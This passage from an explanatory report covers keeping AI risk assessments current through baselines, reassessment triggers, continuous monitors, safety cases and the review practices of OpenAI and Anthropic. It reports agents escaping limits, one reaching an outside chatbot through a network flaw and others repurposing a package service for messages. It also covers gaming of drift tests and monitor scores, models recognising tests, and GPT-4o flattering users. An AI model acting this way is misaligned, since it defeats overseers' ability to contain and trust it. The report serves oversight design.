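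The simplest protection against the sequence above is to compare every update with a fixed baseline as well as with the version in use. If the company requires each version to score within 2 points of the original 95, it accepts the first update, at 93, and rejects the second, at 91. Comparing with the version in use is still useful because it can reveal a loss that the baseline comparison misses. An agent that improved to 99 and then fell to 93 would have lost 6 points but would still be within 2 points of the original.

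Keeping a baseline takes some planning when another company owns the model. Three of the four models in Facchini's first audit were no longer available a year later. A customer can save an old model's answers and compare new versions with them, but can't ask the old model new questions once it is gone.

The rules on when to reassess could use fixed baselines too. Under the FDA's scheme, a manufacturer seeking approval for a new device because it is equivalent to an existing one must compare it with the version of the existing device that the FDA originally authorised, without any changes made later under a plan. The *Code of Practice* can be read similarly. Its trigger depends on whether the justification in the provider's last report still holds, so the natural comparison is with the model described in that report rather than with yesterday's version. On this reading, the daily changes in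 Kwon and Casper's example would count together, though the Code doesn't say so outright. The RAISE Act does add up small steps when defining a frontier model, by counting the compute used in all later fine-tuning, but it has no equivalent rule for deciding whether a model is substantially modified.

### Three proposed triggers

Abraham and Bucknall propose three triggers that outsiders could check, each with its own consequence.

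- A *capability trigger* applies when a model's benchmark results move by more than a set amount, when it starts refusing noticeably more or fewer of a fixed set of risky requests, or when it gains a dangerous ability it did not have before. The provider must then carry out a full new evaluation.
- A *drift trigger* applies when the model's answers to a large, fixed set of prompts differ from earlier ones by more than a set amount, for whatever reason. The provider must update its documentation.
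- A *component trigger* applies when the provider changes a part of the system around the model, such as the system prompt, a filter, the routing or the available tools. The provider must log and disclose the change within a fixed period.

The component trigger is the easiest to apply, because it only requires checking whether a component such as the system prompt has changed, without predicting or measuring the effect. It would have covered the instruction telling Claude Code to write less, so customers would at least have known what had changed when they noticed the decline. The trigger also produces many entries about changes that make no difference, and a customer may stop reading them.

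Drift triggers could catch changes that the provider doesn't know about. The compiler bug that affected Claude in 2025, for example, altered the model's output but was not a deliberate change to any component. Whether a drift trigger would have caught it depends on which prompts are used and how large a difference sets off the trigger. Abraham and Bucknall leave both choices open and describe their numerical thresholds as illustrations. Ordinary variation between runs will set off the trigger if the threshold is too low, but a threshold that is too high will miss changes that affect only a few kinds of request.

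None of the three would help much with an agent that changes itself. The proposal applies to providers that run a model for others, but the notes and programs the office agent writes belong to the customer. The customer could adopt the same idea, for example by treating a newly saved program as a change of component.

Abraham and Bucknall expect providers to resist, because fixed thresholds would cost money, expose them to audits and limit their freedom to make changes quietly. They also acknowledge that providers could game the triggers. A provider that knows which prompts the drift test uses can keep its model's answers to those prompts steady while other answers change. It could do so without meaning to, by adjusting each update until it passes, much as OpenAI weakened its own test of GPT-4o by training on user ratings. A provider could also divide one large change into several that each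 stay below the threshold, unless the rule compares every version with a fixed baseline.

Abraham and Bucknall suggest changing the test questions regularly, or letting qualified outsiders use questions that the provider never sees. They expect this to reduce gaming but not end it. New questions also make it harder to keep a baseline, because nobody knows how the original model would have answered them. To compare the two versions fairly, a tester would have to ask the original model the new questions too, so the provider would have to keep it running.

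## Continuous monitoring and live estimates of risk

A drift trigger works only if somebody keeps measuring the system. Continuous monitoring automates this with software that measures a system in use and raises an alarm when the system departs from what the assessor approved. For example, hourly log-probability tracking does this for a model behind an API. An alarm means the old assessment may no longer hold, but it does not show how large the risk has become. Some tools also try to estimate the risk, recalculating it whenever conditions change. This is much harder, and it has been done longest in nuclear power, where engineers know the parts of the plant and how often they fail.

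### Noticing a rise in the failure rate

Suppose the office agent makes a factual error in 1% of its emails, and the company has accepted that rate. The company now checks emails one at a time and wants to know quickly if the rate rises to 2%. Counting errors in small batches is unreliable, because an agent still at 1% will make two or more errors in a batch of 100 about 26% of the time.

A cumulative-sum detector adds up evidence over many checks. After each one, it updates a score S:

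new S = max(0, old S + x)

Here x is the logarithm of how much more likely the result is at a 2% error rate than at 1%. An error is twice as likely, so it adds ln(2), or 0.693. A correct email is slightly less likely, so it subtracts about 0.010. The score can't fall below zero, so a long good period can't hide a later decline. When the score reaches a threshold, the detector sounds an alarm.

It takes about 68 correct emails to offset what one error adds to the score. At a 1% error rate, there are 99 correct emails for every error, so the score keeps returning to zero. At 2%, there are only 49, so the score rises by an average of about 0.0039 per check.

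A higher threshold makes false alarms rarer but real ones slower. Say the company wants false alarms to be at least 100,000 checks apart on average. A simple mathematical guarantee says that a threshold of ln(100,000), or 11.5, is high enough. At 0.0039 per check, the score takes roughly 2,900 checks to get there. But the guarantee is very cautious, and with that threshold false alarms would really be tens of millions of checks apart. A threshold of about 5.5 is enough for the company's target, and it cuts the average delay to about 1,200 checks. These are approximate delays for thresholds set in this way, starting from a score of zero:

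| Average gap between false alarms | Average delay in noticing a rise from 1% to 2% |
|---|---|
| 10,000 checks | 670 checks |
| 100,000 checks | 1,200 checks |
| 1,000,000 checks | 1,800 checks |

Making false alarms ten times rarer delays detection by only 500 to 600 checks. The size of the change affects the delay more. If the error rate jumped to 5%, a detector tuned for a jump of that size would detect it in fewer than 200 checks.

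The number of days this takes depends on who checks the emails. If employees check 20 emails a day, 1,200 checks take 60 days. That is longer than the average wait of 45 days for a quarterly review, though the review would also need a large test to notice a change from 1% to 2%. Over those 60 days, an agent that writes 1,000 emails a day would make about 1,200 errors instead of 600.

The company could have a second model check all 1,000 emails. Suppose the checker catches 80% of errors but also flags 5% of correct emails. When the true error rate doubles, the share of flagged emails rises only from 5.75% to 6.5%, and the detector needs about 6,000 checks to detect the change. That would still take six days rather than 60, provided the checker's accuracy stays the same.

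### Continuous scanning at the US State Department

The US State Department was one of the first federal agencies to replace some of its periodic security work with continuous monitoring. It had been certifying OpenNet, its worldwide unclassified network, every three years. The government hoped continuous monitoring would also reduce paperwork (Hoover, 2011, *State Department, Auditors Clash On IT Security Monitoring*).

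The department built an application called iPost, which collected data from automated scans at intervals of a few days to two weeks. iPost gave each computer points for its weaknesses. For example, a missing critical security patch added 10 points, a medium one added 6, and an outdated antivirus file added 6 a day after a grace period. iPost also added 5 points if the vulnerability scanner had not reached a computer for 15 days, and more for each further week. It then averaged the points over all the computers at a site, such as an embassy, and gave the site a grade from A to F.

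FedTech (2012) reports that John Streufert, a former State Department official, credited continuous monitoring with a "factor-of-10 reduction of risk" in its first 12 months. By then the programme covered more than 100,000 systems.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, was more cautious. GAO's *Information Security* (2011) found that iPost helped staff find and fix weaknesses faster. Of 40 surveyed officials who used it, 31 looked at it at least once a week, and more than half said the numerical scores helped them decide what to fix first. But GAO found that a lower score did not necessarily mean a lower risk. The department adjusted scores to make them fairer between sites. If a site couldn't fix a problem, the department could move the points to the office responsible, which improved the site's score but left the weakness in place. FedTech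 adds that security officials could raise the weight of a problem that worried them, so scores from different months might not be comparable. If Streufert's tenfold reduction came from these scores, it is weak evidence that attacks became less likely or less harmful.

The scores also left out much of the network, because iPost covered only Windows computers and not the routers, firewalls and databases connected to them. The department had chosen iPost's ten scoring categories partly because existing tools could already measure them. None covered physical security, staff vetting or emergency plans.

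Even for the weaknesses it covered, iPost did not fully measure risk. The department started from a standard severity score for each software flaw and widened the gap between the scores for serious and minor flaws. It did not adjust the scores for its own circumstances, and officials acknowledged that they had not fully considered threats, likelihood or impact. A flaw would therefore add the same number of points on a computer that held visa records as on a spare laptop.

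iPost was supposed to scan every Windows computer weekly, but GAO examined 15 sites over eight weeks and found that only 7% of the 120 weekly scans had reached every computer at the site. More than a quarter reached fewer than 40% of the site's computers. Some computers were switched off, and others were outside the range of addresses the scanner searched.

The department rejected some of the criticism. Its chief financial officer, James Millette, replied that securing every area, as GAO suggested, was "impossible and impracticable", according to Nextgov's *GAO raps State's computer security monitoring program* (2011). That is a reasonable defence of starting with what the tools could measure, but not of treating the resulting score as the department's total risk. GAO also noted that monitoring does not replace an official's explicit decision to accept a risk, and that the department had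 not used iPost's results to update OpenNet's security plan.

### Risk monitors at nuclear plants

A nuclear plant's probabilistic risk assessment normally gives an average risk over time, but the risk on a particular day depends on which equipment is working. *Development and Application of an Operational Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, about work at Ontario Power Generation, explains that maintenance decisions for a running plant are better based on its actual configuration.

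In the earlier example of two pumps with a shared power supply, the chance of losing the cooling was about 101 in a million per year. If a crew takes one pump out for repair, the other pump's failure (a one in 1,000 chance) is enough to stop the cooling, and the risk rises to about 1,100 in a million per year until the repair is finished. A risk monitor makes the same kind of calculation with a model of the whole plant.

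Operators must also consider how long the higher risk lasts. Suppose the risk of damage to the reactor's core is normally one in 100,000 a year, and a repair raises it to one in 10,000 a year for seven days. The added probability of core damage is

(1/10,000 − 1/100,000) × 7/365 ≈ 1.7 in a million

*Use of Probabilistic Safety Assessment for Configuration Risk Management* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2024) describes the thresholds for a plant in China. An added probability of one in a million puts planned maintenance in a yellow zone, where staff must take measures to manage the risk. Ten in a million puts it in a red zone, which staff must not enter intentionally. The seven-day repair would be in the yellow zone. The software also calculates how long the plant can stay in a given state before the added probability reaches one in a million, which is about four days in this case. Staff can extend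 that limit up to tenfold if they assess the risk and take precautions.

US nuclear plants have had to assess and manage the risk of maintenance since a rule change in 1999. *Implementation of Risk Monitor at a U.S. Nuclear Power Plant* (Moreno, Tirsun and Trull, 2019) gives an example in which planners had scheduled work on two pumps from different safety systems at the same time. The risk monitor put the combination in its yellow category. When they scheduled the repairs one after the other, both stayed green.

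The first risk monitors went into service in 1988, and by the end of 2003 there were more than 110, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *CSNI Technical Opinion Papers* (2005).

Risk monitors work because engineers have a model of how the plant's parts depend on one another, with an estimated failure rate for each part. The model also already covers most daily changes, such as a pump being out of service. When the plant's design changes, people have to update the model. Operators call a risk assessment "living" if they keep it up to date in this way.

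Even a live risk estimate covers only what is in its model. The model that Moreno and colleagues describe for normal operation leaves out floods and high winds. The plant has two reactors with separate models, so if a crew takes a shared system out of service, someone has to enter the change in both. In an older critique, the Union of Concerned Scientists objected that nuclear risk calculations covered only damage to the reactor core and left out the spent fuel stored in pools. Updating such a calculation every hour would still leave out the pools.

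A company could borrow part of this method for an AI agent. It could test the office agent with and without human approval of outgoing emails, then look up the matching failure rate whenever someone turns approval on or off. But this covers only configurations the company has already tested. If the provider changes the model, the company has no failure rates for the new version.

### Dynamic risk assessment for networks and devices

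Computer networks fall between power plants and AI models. Their owners can list many of the parts, but attackers change their methods, and a machine under attack has no dependable failure rate.

*Dynamic Risk Assessment in IT Environments* (Mirzaei, de Fuentes and González Manzano, 2018) reviewed 27 attempts to keep a network's risk estimate current. Like the standard method, these combine the likelihood of each threat with its impact on each asset, but they let these values change over time. New kinds of attack can appear, known attacks can become more frequent or severe, and the owner can add a device or fix a vulnerability. An asset's value can change too, though few of the methods allowed for changing priorities.

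Intrusion alarms can provide evidence for updating a risk estimate. Suppose 1% of a company's machines are compromised at any time, and an alarm goes off on 90% of compromised machines and 5% of healthy ones. Among 10,000 machines, there would be 90 correct alarms and 495 false ones, so a machine with an alarm has about a 15% chance of being compromised (90 out of 585). This calculation applies Bayes' rule, which revises a probability given new evidence. The company can combine the new probability with the value of the data on the machine, and revise both as more evidence arrives.

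The answer depends heavily on the starting figures. If only 0.1% of the machines were compromised, the same alarm would mean a less than 2% chance that the machine was compromised. Practitioners in the 2018 study distrusted automated assessment partly because it needs such figures.

*Dynamic real-time risk analytics of uncontrollable states in complex internet of things* (Radanliev, De Roure and colleagues, 2020), a later paper by some of the same researchers, proposes a way to do this for connected devices. It starts from an organisation's goals and maps what each one depends on, so that new data about one device would change the estimated chance of failure for everything that relies on it. Engineers from Cisco and Fujitsu helped check the design in four workshops, where experts confirmed the concepts they considered valid, merged duplicates and removed conflicting ones. This is evidence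 that the engineers found the categories sensible, but not that the model would give accurate probabilities for a network in use.

### CENTRY

*CENTRY* (Banerjee and Raju, 2026) applies a similar idea to AI. It treats an AI system's risk as a hidden state that a monitor must keep estimating from the system's behaviour. CENTRY monitors the system's inputs and outputs, without needing access to the model's weights, and maintains separate risk ratings for the system's data, hardware and model.

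For each interaction, CENTRY predicts how the system will behave. It then measures how surprising the actual behaviour was, as the negative logarithm of the probability it had assigned to that behaviour. It updates its estimates of the three hidden states and, if a rating is too high, changes the system's configuration. It also adjusts its predictive model.

In Banerjee and Raju's worked example, a clinician asks an AI assistant about taking two medicines together. CENTRY assigns a 96% probability to a cautious answer and 4% to a confident, unsourced one. The assistant gives the second kind, replying, "No special review or monitoring is needed." The surprise is −ln(0.04), or about 3.2, which is above the chosen limit of 2.5, so CENTRY flags the answer for investigation.

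CENTRY then estimates which part of the system is responsible. In the example, the hidden state for data risk has an average of 0.50 and a standard deviation of 0.25, and the rating is the probability that this state is above zero. Zero is two standard deviations below the average, so the rating is 97.7%, far above the 30% limit. The ratings for the hardware and the model are below 4%. CENTRY therefore disables a poorly documented information source and requires two approved sources to agree before the assistant can give a confident answer. It predicts that this will reduce the data rating to about 2%.

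Banerjee and Raju chose all these numbers to illustrate the method. They have not tested CENTRY on any AI system, so there is no evidence yet of how often it would detect a real problem or correctly identify its source. They suggest tests such as deliberately degrading the data, restricting the hardware or substituting a weaker model, then checking whether only the matching rating rises.

The theorems about how CENTRY would behave rest on demanding assumptions. One theorem puts an upper limit on the average time a rating takes to cross its threshold after the risk rises to a new, lasting level. It assumes that CENTRY's model uses the correct new value from the moment of the change, but in practice, detecting the change is a large part of the problem. The theorem also assumes that the hidden state follows a simple linear process with bell-shaped random variation.

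Another theorem limits false alarms in a stable system:

share of ratings that are false alarms ≤ ½ × e^(−d²/2)

Here d is the distance from the normal level to the alarm threshold, in standard deviations. With a threshold three standard deviations away, at most about 0.56% of ratings would be false alarms, or up to five or six a day at 1,000 ratings a day. Like the delay theorem, this one assumes bell-shaped variation, and someone would have to check that assumption for each system.

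A deeper difficulty is linking a rating to actual harm. Banerjee and Raju define risk as the expected amount of harm, but CENTRY observes neither the harm nor its probability. It would identify the causes of unusual behaviour using a database of past cases with supporting evidence, and this database might be small at first. New cases would stay provisional until further evidence supported them, so that CENTRY did not learn from its own unconfirmed conclusions. Banerjee and Raju also point out that a surprising answer may be harmless and an expected one dangerous. For example, if an assistant had flattered its users from the start, more flattery would not be surprising.

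Nuclear risk monitors begin with known parts and calculate how a change to one of them affects the risk. CENTRY would have to work backwards from behaviour to causes, and different causes can produce the same behaviour. A confident, unsourced answer might come from bad data, a new version of the model or a change in the system prompt. CENTRY also does not model outside tools, human oversight or other AI systems as separate sources of risk, though Banerjee and Raju say others could add them.

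### Where monitoring goes wrong

Monitoring a system more often does not help with harms that nobody measures. Hourly user ratings of GPT-4o could have stayed high while the model was flattering people, because many users liked the flattery. A monitor can track indirect signs of unknown problems, such as longer conversations or unusual tool use, but a person then has to find out whether those signs matter.

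Some harms can be measured only long after the decision that caused them. Suppose a bank's model approves 100 loans a day, and the bank learns a year later which borrowers have failed to repay. If the failure rate doubles from 1% to 2%, the detector described above needs about 1,200 results to notice, or 12 days' worth of loans, but those results only start arriving a year after the change. Tracking missed payments in the first few months would be faster but less reliable. The bank also never learns whether the people it turned down would have repaid.

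Zhang and colleagues, whose work Banerjee and Raju summarise, address the shortage of reliable results by combining a few true labels with many model-generated ones. Their method limits the rate of false alarms and is intended to detect harmful shifts. It still needs some true labels, so the bank would still have to wait a year for final outcomes.

A correct alarm doesn't reduce risk unless someone acts on it. The State Department was supposed to send a warning letter to any site with a grade of C− or below for three months in a row. Between April 2009 and March 2010 it sent letters to 62 of its 483 sites, but GAO found that it had missed six others, and that 33 of the sites it had warned should have received further letters. iPost also did not show who was responsible for security at each site, and the department refused GAO's recommendation to name those people. A later GAO review found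 that 23,689 pieces of the department's hardware had reached the end of their supported life.

Frequent false alarms can lead people to ignore real ones. If a company runs 100 detectors that each make 1,000 checks a day and average one false alarm per 100,000 checks, it will get about one false alarm a day. If it also has five real problems a year, only about one alarm in 74 is real. The company could raise the thresholds, which would slow detection, or require two different signals before it wakes anyone at night.

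People can also improve a score without reducing the risk. One State Department official told GAO that the letter grades helped in deciding whether to fix weaknesses or do other work, and that any grade below an A was the cue to fix them. This is sensible if the grade measures the right things, but with iPost it could mean neglecting an unscanned router because all the Windows computers scored well. The problem may be worse if a developer trains an AI model on the monitor's scores, because the model can learn to produce whatever scores well. The developer can reduce this risk by keeping some checks out of training and comparing the scores with complaints, incidents and other evidence.

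Monitoring an agent closely can also invade people's privacy. To check the office agent's emails, the company's monitor has to read them, including any that mention an employee's health or pay. If it keeps copies, they become another target for thieves. The company could check a random sample, remove personal details first or delete the records after a few weeks. Each of these measures makes some problems harder to find. iPost, for example, overwrote or deleted its detailed scan data, so its users couldn't check whether scans had been failing for months.

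Monitors also change and break down. One vendor did not keep its scanner up to date with the national list of known software flaws. When the State Department switched to a new scanner, it had to adjust the scores because the two tools rated weaknesses differently. The department's documents gave three different point ranges for the same kind of failure, and it had no formal tests to confirm that iPost's programs followed the stated scoring rules.

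If the monitor is an AI model behind an API, its provider can change it without notice. In the email-checking example, suppose the monitor starts wrongly flagging 5.8% of correct emails instead of 5%. The detector would respond as if the agent's error rate had doubled. If the monitor became slightly more lenient instead, it could hide a real doubling.

The company can test the monitor much as engineers proof-test emergency equipment, by regularly adding emails with known errors and emails known to be correct to the stream and counting how many of each the checker flags. It should vary these test emails and keep them out of the agent's memory. It should also follow iPost's example and treat missing data as a warning, because a monitor that has stopped working produces no alarms.

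## Safety arguments kept up to date, and the place of periodic review

When a monitor raises an alarm, the company has to work out which of its conclusions about the agent are now in doubt. This is easier if it has written down what each conclusion depends on, as it would in a safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) traces safety cases to industries such as energy, petrochemicals and transport. After accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that the design rules in those industries did not push companies to examine safety thoroughly. In a safety case, the developer must argue that the system itself poses an acceptable risk. Test results and good procedures count only as evidence, and reviewers assume the system is unsafe until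 the argument convinces them.

### A small safety case

The office agent's safety case could start from a top claim that, on average, no more than two unauthorised emails a year will reach outsiders. Three smaller claims support it:

- *Claim 1.* The agent tries to send such an email in at most 300 of every million tasks. The evidence is the 10,000 clean tests described earlier.
- *Claim 2.* A separate filter, which holds any outside email that no employee has approved, stops at least 99% of these attempts. The company sent 300 unapproved emails through the filter and it stopped them all, so the same formula (p ≈ 3/n) puts its failure rate at no more than 1%.
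- *Claim 3.* The agent has no other way to send messages to outsiders. The evidence is a list of its tools and permissions.

At 1,000 tasks a day, the expected number of unauthorised emails that get through is at most

1,000 × 365 × 0.0003 × 0.01 ≈ 1.1 a year

This is below the limit of two. Each of the two bounds has up to a 5% chance of being too low, so the company can be at least 90% confident in the result, provided its assumptions hold. To keep the case current, it ties each assumption to an indicator, which is something it can measure:

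| Assumption | Indicator | Breached if | Claim in doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| The provider has not changed the model | Hourly log-probability test | The test detects a change | 1 |
| The tests included sessions as long as real ones | Compactions per session | A session has more than any test did | 1 |
| The filter works as it did when tested | Unapproved emails planted each week | One gets through | 2 |
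| The list of tools is complete | The agent's logs | A log shows an unlisted tool | 3 |
| The agent handles about 1,000 tasks a day | Average daily count | The average passes 1,800 | Top claim |

The last threshold comes from the arithmetic, because at about 1,826 tasks a day the expected number of emails reaches two.

In 2015, Ewen Denney, Ganesh Pai and Ibrahim Habli proposed "dynamic safety cases", which engineers would revise throughout a system's life using data from its operation. UL 4600, an American safety standard for self-driving cars and other autonomous products, includes a similar idea, safety performance indicators. Each is a measurement with a threshold, tied to a claim in the safety case. The method is still new for the most capable AI systems, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes the debate about it as "nascent".

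If the log-probability test detects a change, claim 1 loses its support, because the 10,000 tests were of a different model. The top claim then loses its support too, and the company might block the agent's outside emails until it has tested the new version. The company can use the argument's structure to work out how many tests it needs. If the filter still stops 99% of attempts, the top claim holds with up to about 548 attempts per million tasks, so roughly 5,500 tests with no attempts would be just enough.

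Claim 3 also depends on the model, because a more capable model might find a way to send messages that isn't on the list of tools. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents did this by turning an internal service for managing software packages into a message board. But neither claim 2 nor claim 3 mentions the model, so both seem to survive. If nobody has recorded the link between claim 3 and the model, the alarm won't prompt anyone to recheck that claim.

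The company can guard against missing links in its safety argument by tracking an indicator for the top claim itself, in this case the number of unauthorised emails that reach outsiders. If the true average were two a year, six or more would get through in fewer than 2% of years. If the company counted six in a year while every other indicator stayed normal, its argument would probably be missing something. However, the company would learn this only after the emails had gone out.

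That drawback makes counting unusable for catastrophic harm. In one sketch by Buhl and colleagues, the developer must show that the yearly chance of the AI system causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths is below one in ten million. No feasible number of tests could measure this directly. The developer instead argues that the model lacks the abilities it would need to cause such harm, and supports this with evaluations of each ability. The case includes a buffer for a year of expected improvement in prompting and surrounding software, and another for further training using up to 10% of the original compute. Once the model exceeds these buffers, the developer must write a new case.

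A compute buffer suits an argument about what a model can do, but fine-tuning that uses only a small part of the buffer can still change how the model tends to behave. Buhl and colleagues offer the sketch to illustrate the format and do not claim that a real case like it would be sound.

### OpenAI's staged reviews

In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, OpenAI said developers should have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star". OpenAI was still writing its own framework, and expected the rigour of aviation or nuclear power to be hard to match because new complexity emerges at each level of capability.

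OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, covers three stages: research, use by staff and release to the public. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), says that a model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before each move to the next stage. Repeating the review makes sense because the reasons for thinking the model safe change. During training, OpenAI does not trust the model to behave as intended, so it relies on isolation and monitoring. Once staff start using the model, it can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code. The isolation argument then no longer applies, and OpenAI depends more on the model's own behaviour and on filters.

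An incident on 20 September shows what can happen when a claim fails. An agent in training exploited a flaw in how its environment looked up internet addresses and sent a question to an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞, monitoring caught this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the job. It then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October while it investigated and added blocks in two independent layers.

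OpenAI had relied on the claim that its models could not reach the internet, and it stopped the work that depended on this until it had made repairs. Its systems now stop a job automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. It is much harder to find an indicator for the claim that a model will behave as intended when staff use it, though OpenAI tries to test this, partly by replaying records of past work by its coding agent.

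OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* promises a written justification for accepting the risks of each deployed model, including foreseeable conditions under which the justification "may no longer hold". These conditions are close to a list of assumptions, although the framework doesn't require an indicator for each one. For models under the EU's rules, OpenAI promises a new assessment and an updated report on much the same grounds as those in the Code of Practice, such as a serious incident.

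For its most capable models, OpenAI also decides every six months whether to update the report. It considers an update unnecessary if the model's capabilities "have not materially changed", a looser condition than the matching exception in the EU's Code. Read literally, this condition would let OpenAI skip an update after giving a model new tools.

Most of the checking is internal. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can review decisions at each stage, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. The framework says only that the company "may" seek outside opinions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, goes further and names four organisations that will evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The pilot has protocols for a secure on-site workspace, conflicts of interest,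 disputes and publication.

### Anthropic's risk reports

Under version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, Anthropic publishes its arguments in a risk report every three to six months. Each report covers every publicly available model, plus internal models that could pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds than those in earlier reports. Anthropic must also publish a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed in public, and within 30 days of determining that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks.

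The section on misalignment in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August is laid out much like a safety case, with eight main claims. The third is that undetected severe, pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely". Four claims support it, drawing on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, the training of the current models, and tests of their alignment. Each on its own supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", so the stronger conclusion requires them to be at least partly independent. One limitation the report lists is that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. If so, the alignment tests and much of the experience with earlier models could mislead for the same reason.

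Each report describes the situation on a coverage date up to 30 days before publication. If four important changes happen a year, the earlier formula for delayed reports implies that a report with a one-month delay is outdated 55% of the time on a three-month cycle and 69% of the time on a six-month cycle. The separate analyses should reduce these percentages. The August report's coverage date was 15 July. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) remarked that such a gap would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seemed long. Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* (2025), published in October, relied largely on evidence up to 20 August.

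The reports have led Anthropic to correct itself in public. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) says that the August report disclosed an 11-month gap in filtering and downgraded a verdict from February. Anthropic's policy requires each report to cover noteworthy departures from the protections described in the last one. But 11 months is a long time for a claim about protections to be wrong. A daily count of the exchanges the filters had checked, with an alarm if it fell to zero, could have revealed the gap much sooner.

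Anthropic staff write the report and colleagues criticise it, then the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy approve it. They must share it with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. Those two bodies need to approve it only if the case for going ahead depends heavily on a comparison with the risks from other companies' models. Outside review is compulsory if a report leaves out important information and covers a model that Anthropic has judged able to automate AI research. The Trust can request a review in other cases, but according to thezvi it had not done so for the August report.

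METR reviewed parts of that report anyway. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had only the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic also supplied extensive private data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

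That second review shows why outside checks matter, because the company and an informed outsider interpreted the evidence on a threshold differently. It came out on 5 November, 113 days after the coverage date. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* welcomes the transparency the risk reports add, but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting.

### A different schedule for each part

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose outside audits of the companies that build the most capable models. They warn that an audit's conclusion can become misleading in some respects within days or weeks. Each finding should therefore state its assumptions and lapse automatically when an important one stops being true.

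A combined approach would use three kinds of review. Auditors would examine slow-changing matters, such as governance and safety culture, in depth at regular intervals. New releases and serious incidents would each prompt a review. Software would continuously monitor whatever changes fastest, such as the behaviour of a model behind an API, for signs that an earlier conclusion no longer holds.

Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, give some reasons for dividing the work in this way. Internal auditors are staff or contractors who report to the board instead of to the managers they examine. Gomez and colleagues consider yearly, half-yearly, quarterly, ad hoc and continuous audits, and rate what different audits would involve:

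| What the audit examines | How quickly findings go out of date | Cost | Disruption to releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's abilities and safeguards | Fast | High | High |
| Surrounding systems, such as access controls and monitoring | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Governance, such as who can stop a release | Slow | Low | Low |
| All of these together | Slow | High | Medium |

These ratings are judgements, but they suggest a sensible way to divide the work. Governance audits are fairly cheap and their findings stay valid for a long time, so a company could do them once or twice a year. Model audits need scarce specialists. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models come out about every 110 days, so a yearly audit would miss most releases. Automated checks can help between model audits.

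But governance may change faster than the table implies. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026. The August risk report lists the changes since the previous report, including new thresholds for automated research and biological weapons and changes to how the company reviews the reports. Some of the revisions may have been minor, but an auditor who examined the policy in March would have needed to look again by summer. A change to the rules for approving a model should probably prompt a review, as a change to the model does.

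Brundage and colleagues also define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit can justify:

- *AAL-1* is the best of current practice. Auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, and mainly assess a particular system. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as the starting point for all frontier AI.
- *AAL-2* requires more access to private information and less reliance on the company's statements, and it covers more of the company's risks. They recommend it as a near-term goal for the leading developers.
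- *AAL-3* would take still less on trust and examine more of the company's systems and procedures.
- *AAL-4* would let auditors rule out significant deception by the company.

They consider the top two levels technically and organisationally infeasible for now, and call for research and trials to make them feasible. Depending on the level and scope, auditors might need access to staff, records of computing use and decisions, and the model's internal workings and training methods. To protect secrets, some auditors could read sensitive material only at the company's offices, under a strict confidentiality agreement.

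These levels are separate from how current an audit is. An AAL-1 audit repeated every week would be current, but the auditors would still depend mostly on the company's own account. A single deeper audit might uncover a false statement but be out of date a month later.

### The case for a fixed date

Scheduled reviews are still useful to a company that has good indicators and reviews changes promptly, partly because they can be more thorough. Software can count how often a filter ran, but it can't easily show whether an engineer felt able to delay a release, or why managers overruled someone who objected. Auditors learn this by interviewing people and reading records, which they won't have time to do after every change.

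Outsiders also need a fixed version of the safety argument to examine. METR could disagree with Anthropic about a threshold because both were discussing the models of 15 July. If Anthropic had edited its argument every day, METR might have spent weeks criticising a version that the company no longer defended. A dated version also lets later reviewers check who was right.

The most important reason to keep periodic review may be that it happens on a set date, whether or not anyone has noticed a problem. Triggers and indicators fail without warning if nobody has set them up to track the right thing. However Anthropic's filtering gap was first discovered, the company had a report due in which it had to account for such departures, and named executives had to approve that report.

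Critics can fairly object that periodic review becomes a formality. Practitioners in the 2018 study made a similar complaint about security at smaller firms, and Brundage and colleagues worry that AI audits could become a "checkbox exercise". Anthropic commissions an outside review of its compliance about once a year. This review checks whether the company followed its main procedures, not whether its conclusions were right, so a company could pass while badly underestimating a risk.

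Continuously updated documents can become a formality just as easily. In Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's collection, which AI tools edited daily, dozens of statements were out of date. A safety case can have a recent date because somebody changed it without reconsidering the argument. Owners can also silence an alarm by relaxing its threshold. If the office agent's workload reached 1,900 tasks a day, someone might raise the limit to 2,500 because nothing bad had happened, and the arithmetic behind the top claim would no longer hold.

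Buhl and colleagues cite a similar, long-standing criticism of safety cases, that they give false assurance because a good one is hard to write and review. Practitioners mostly consider safety cases effective, but there is little empirical evidence either way.

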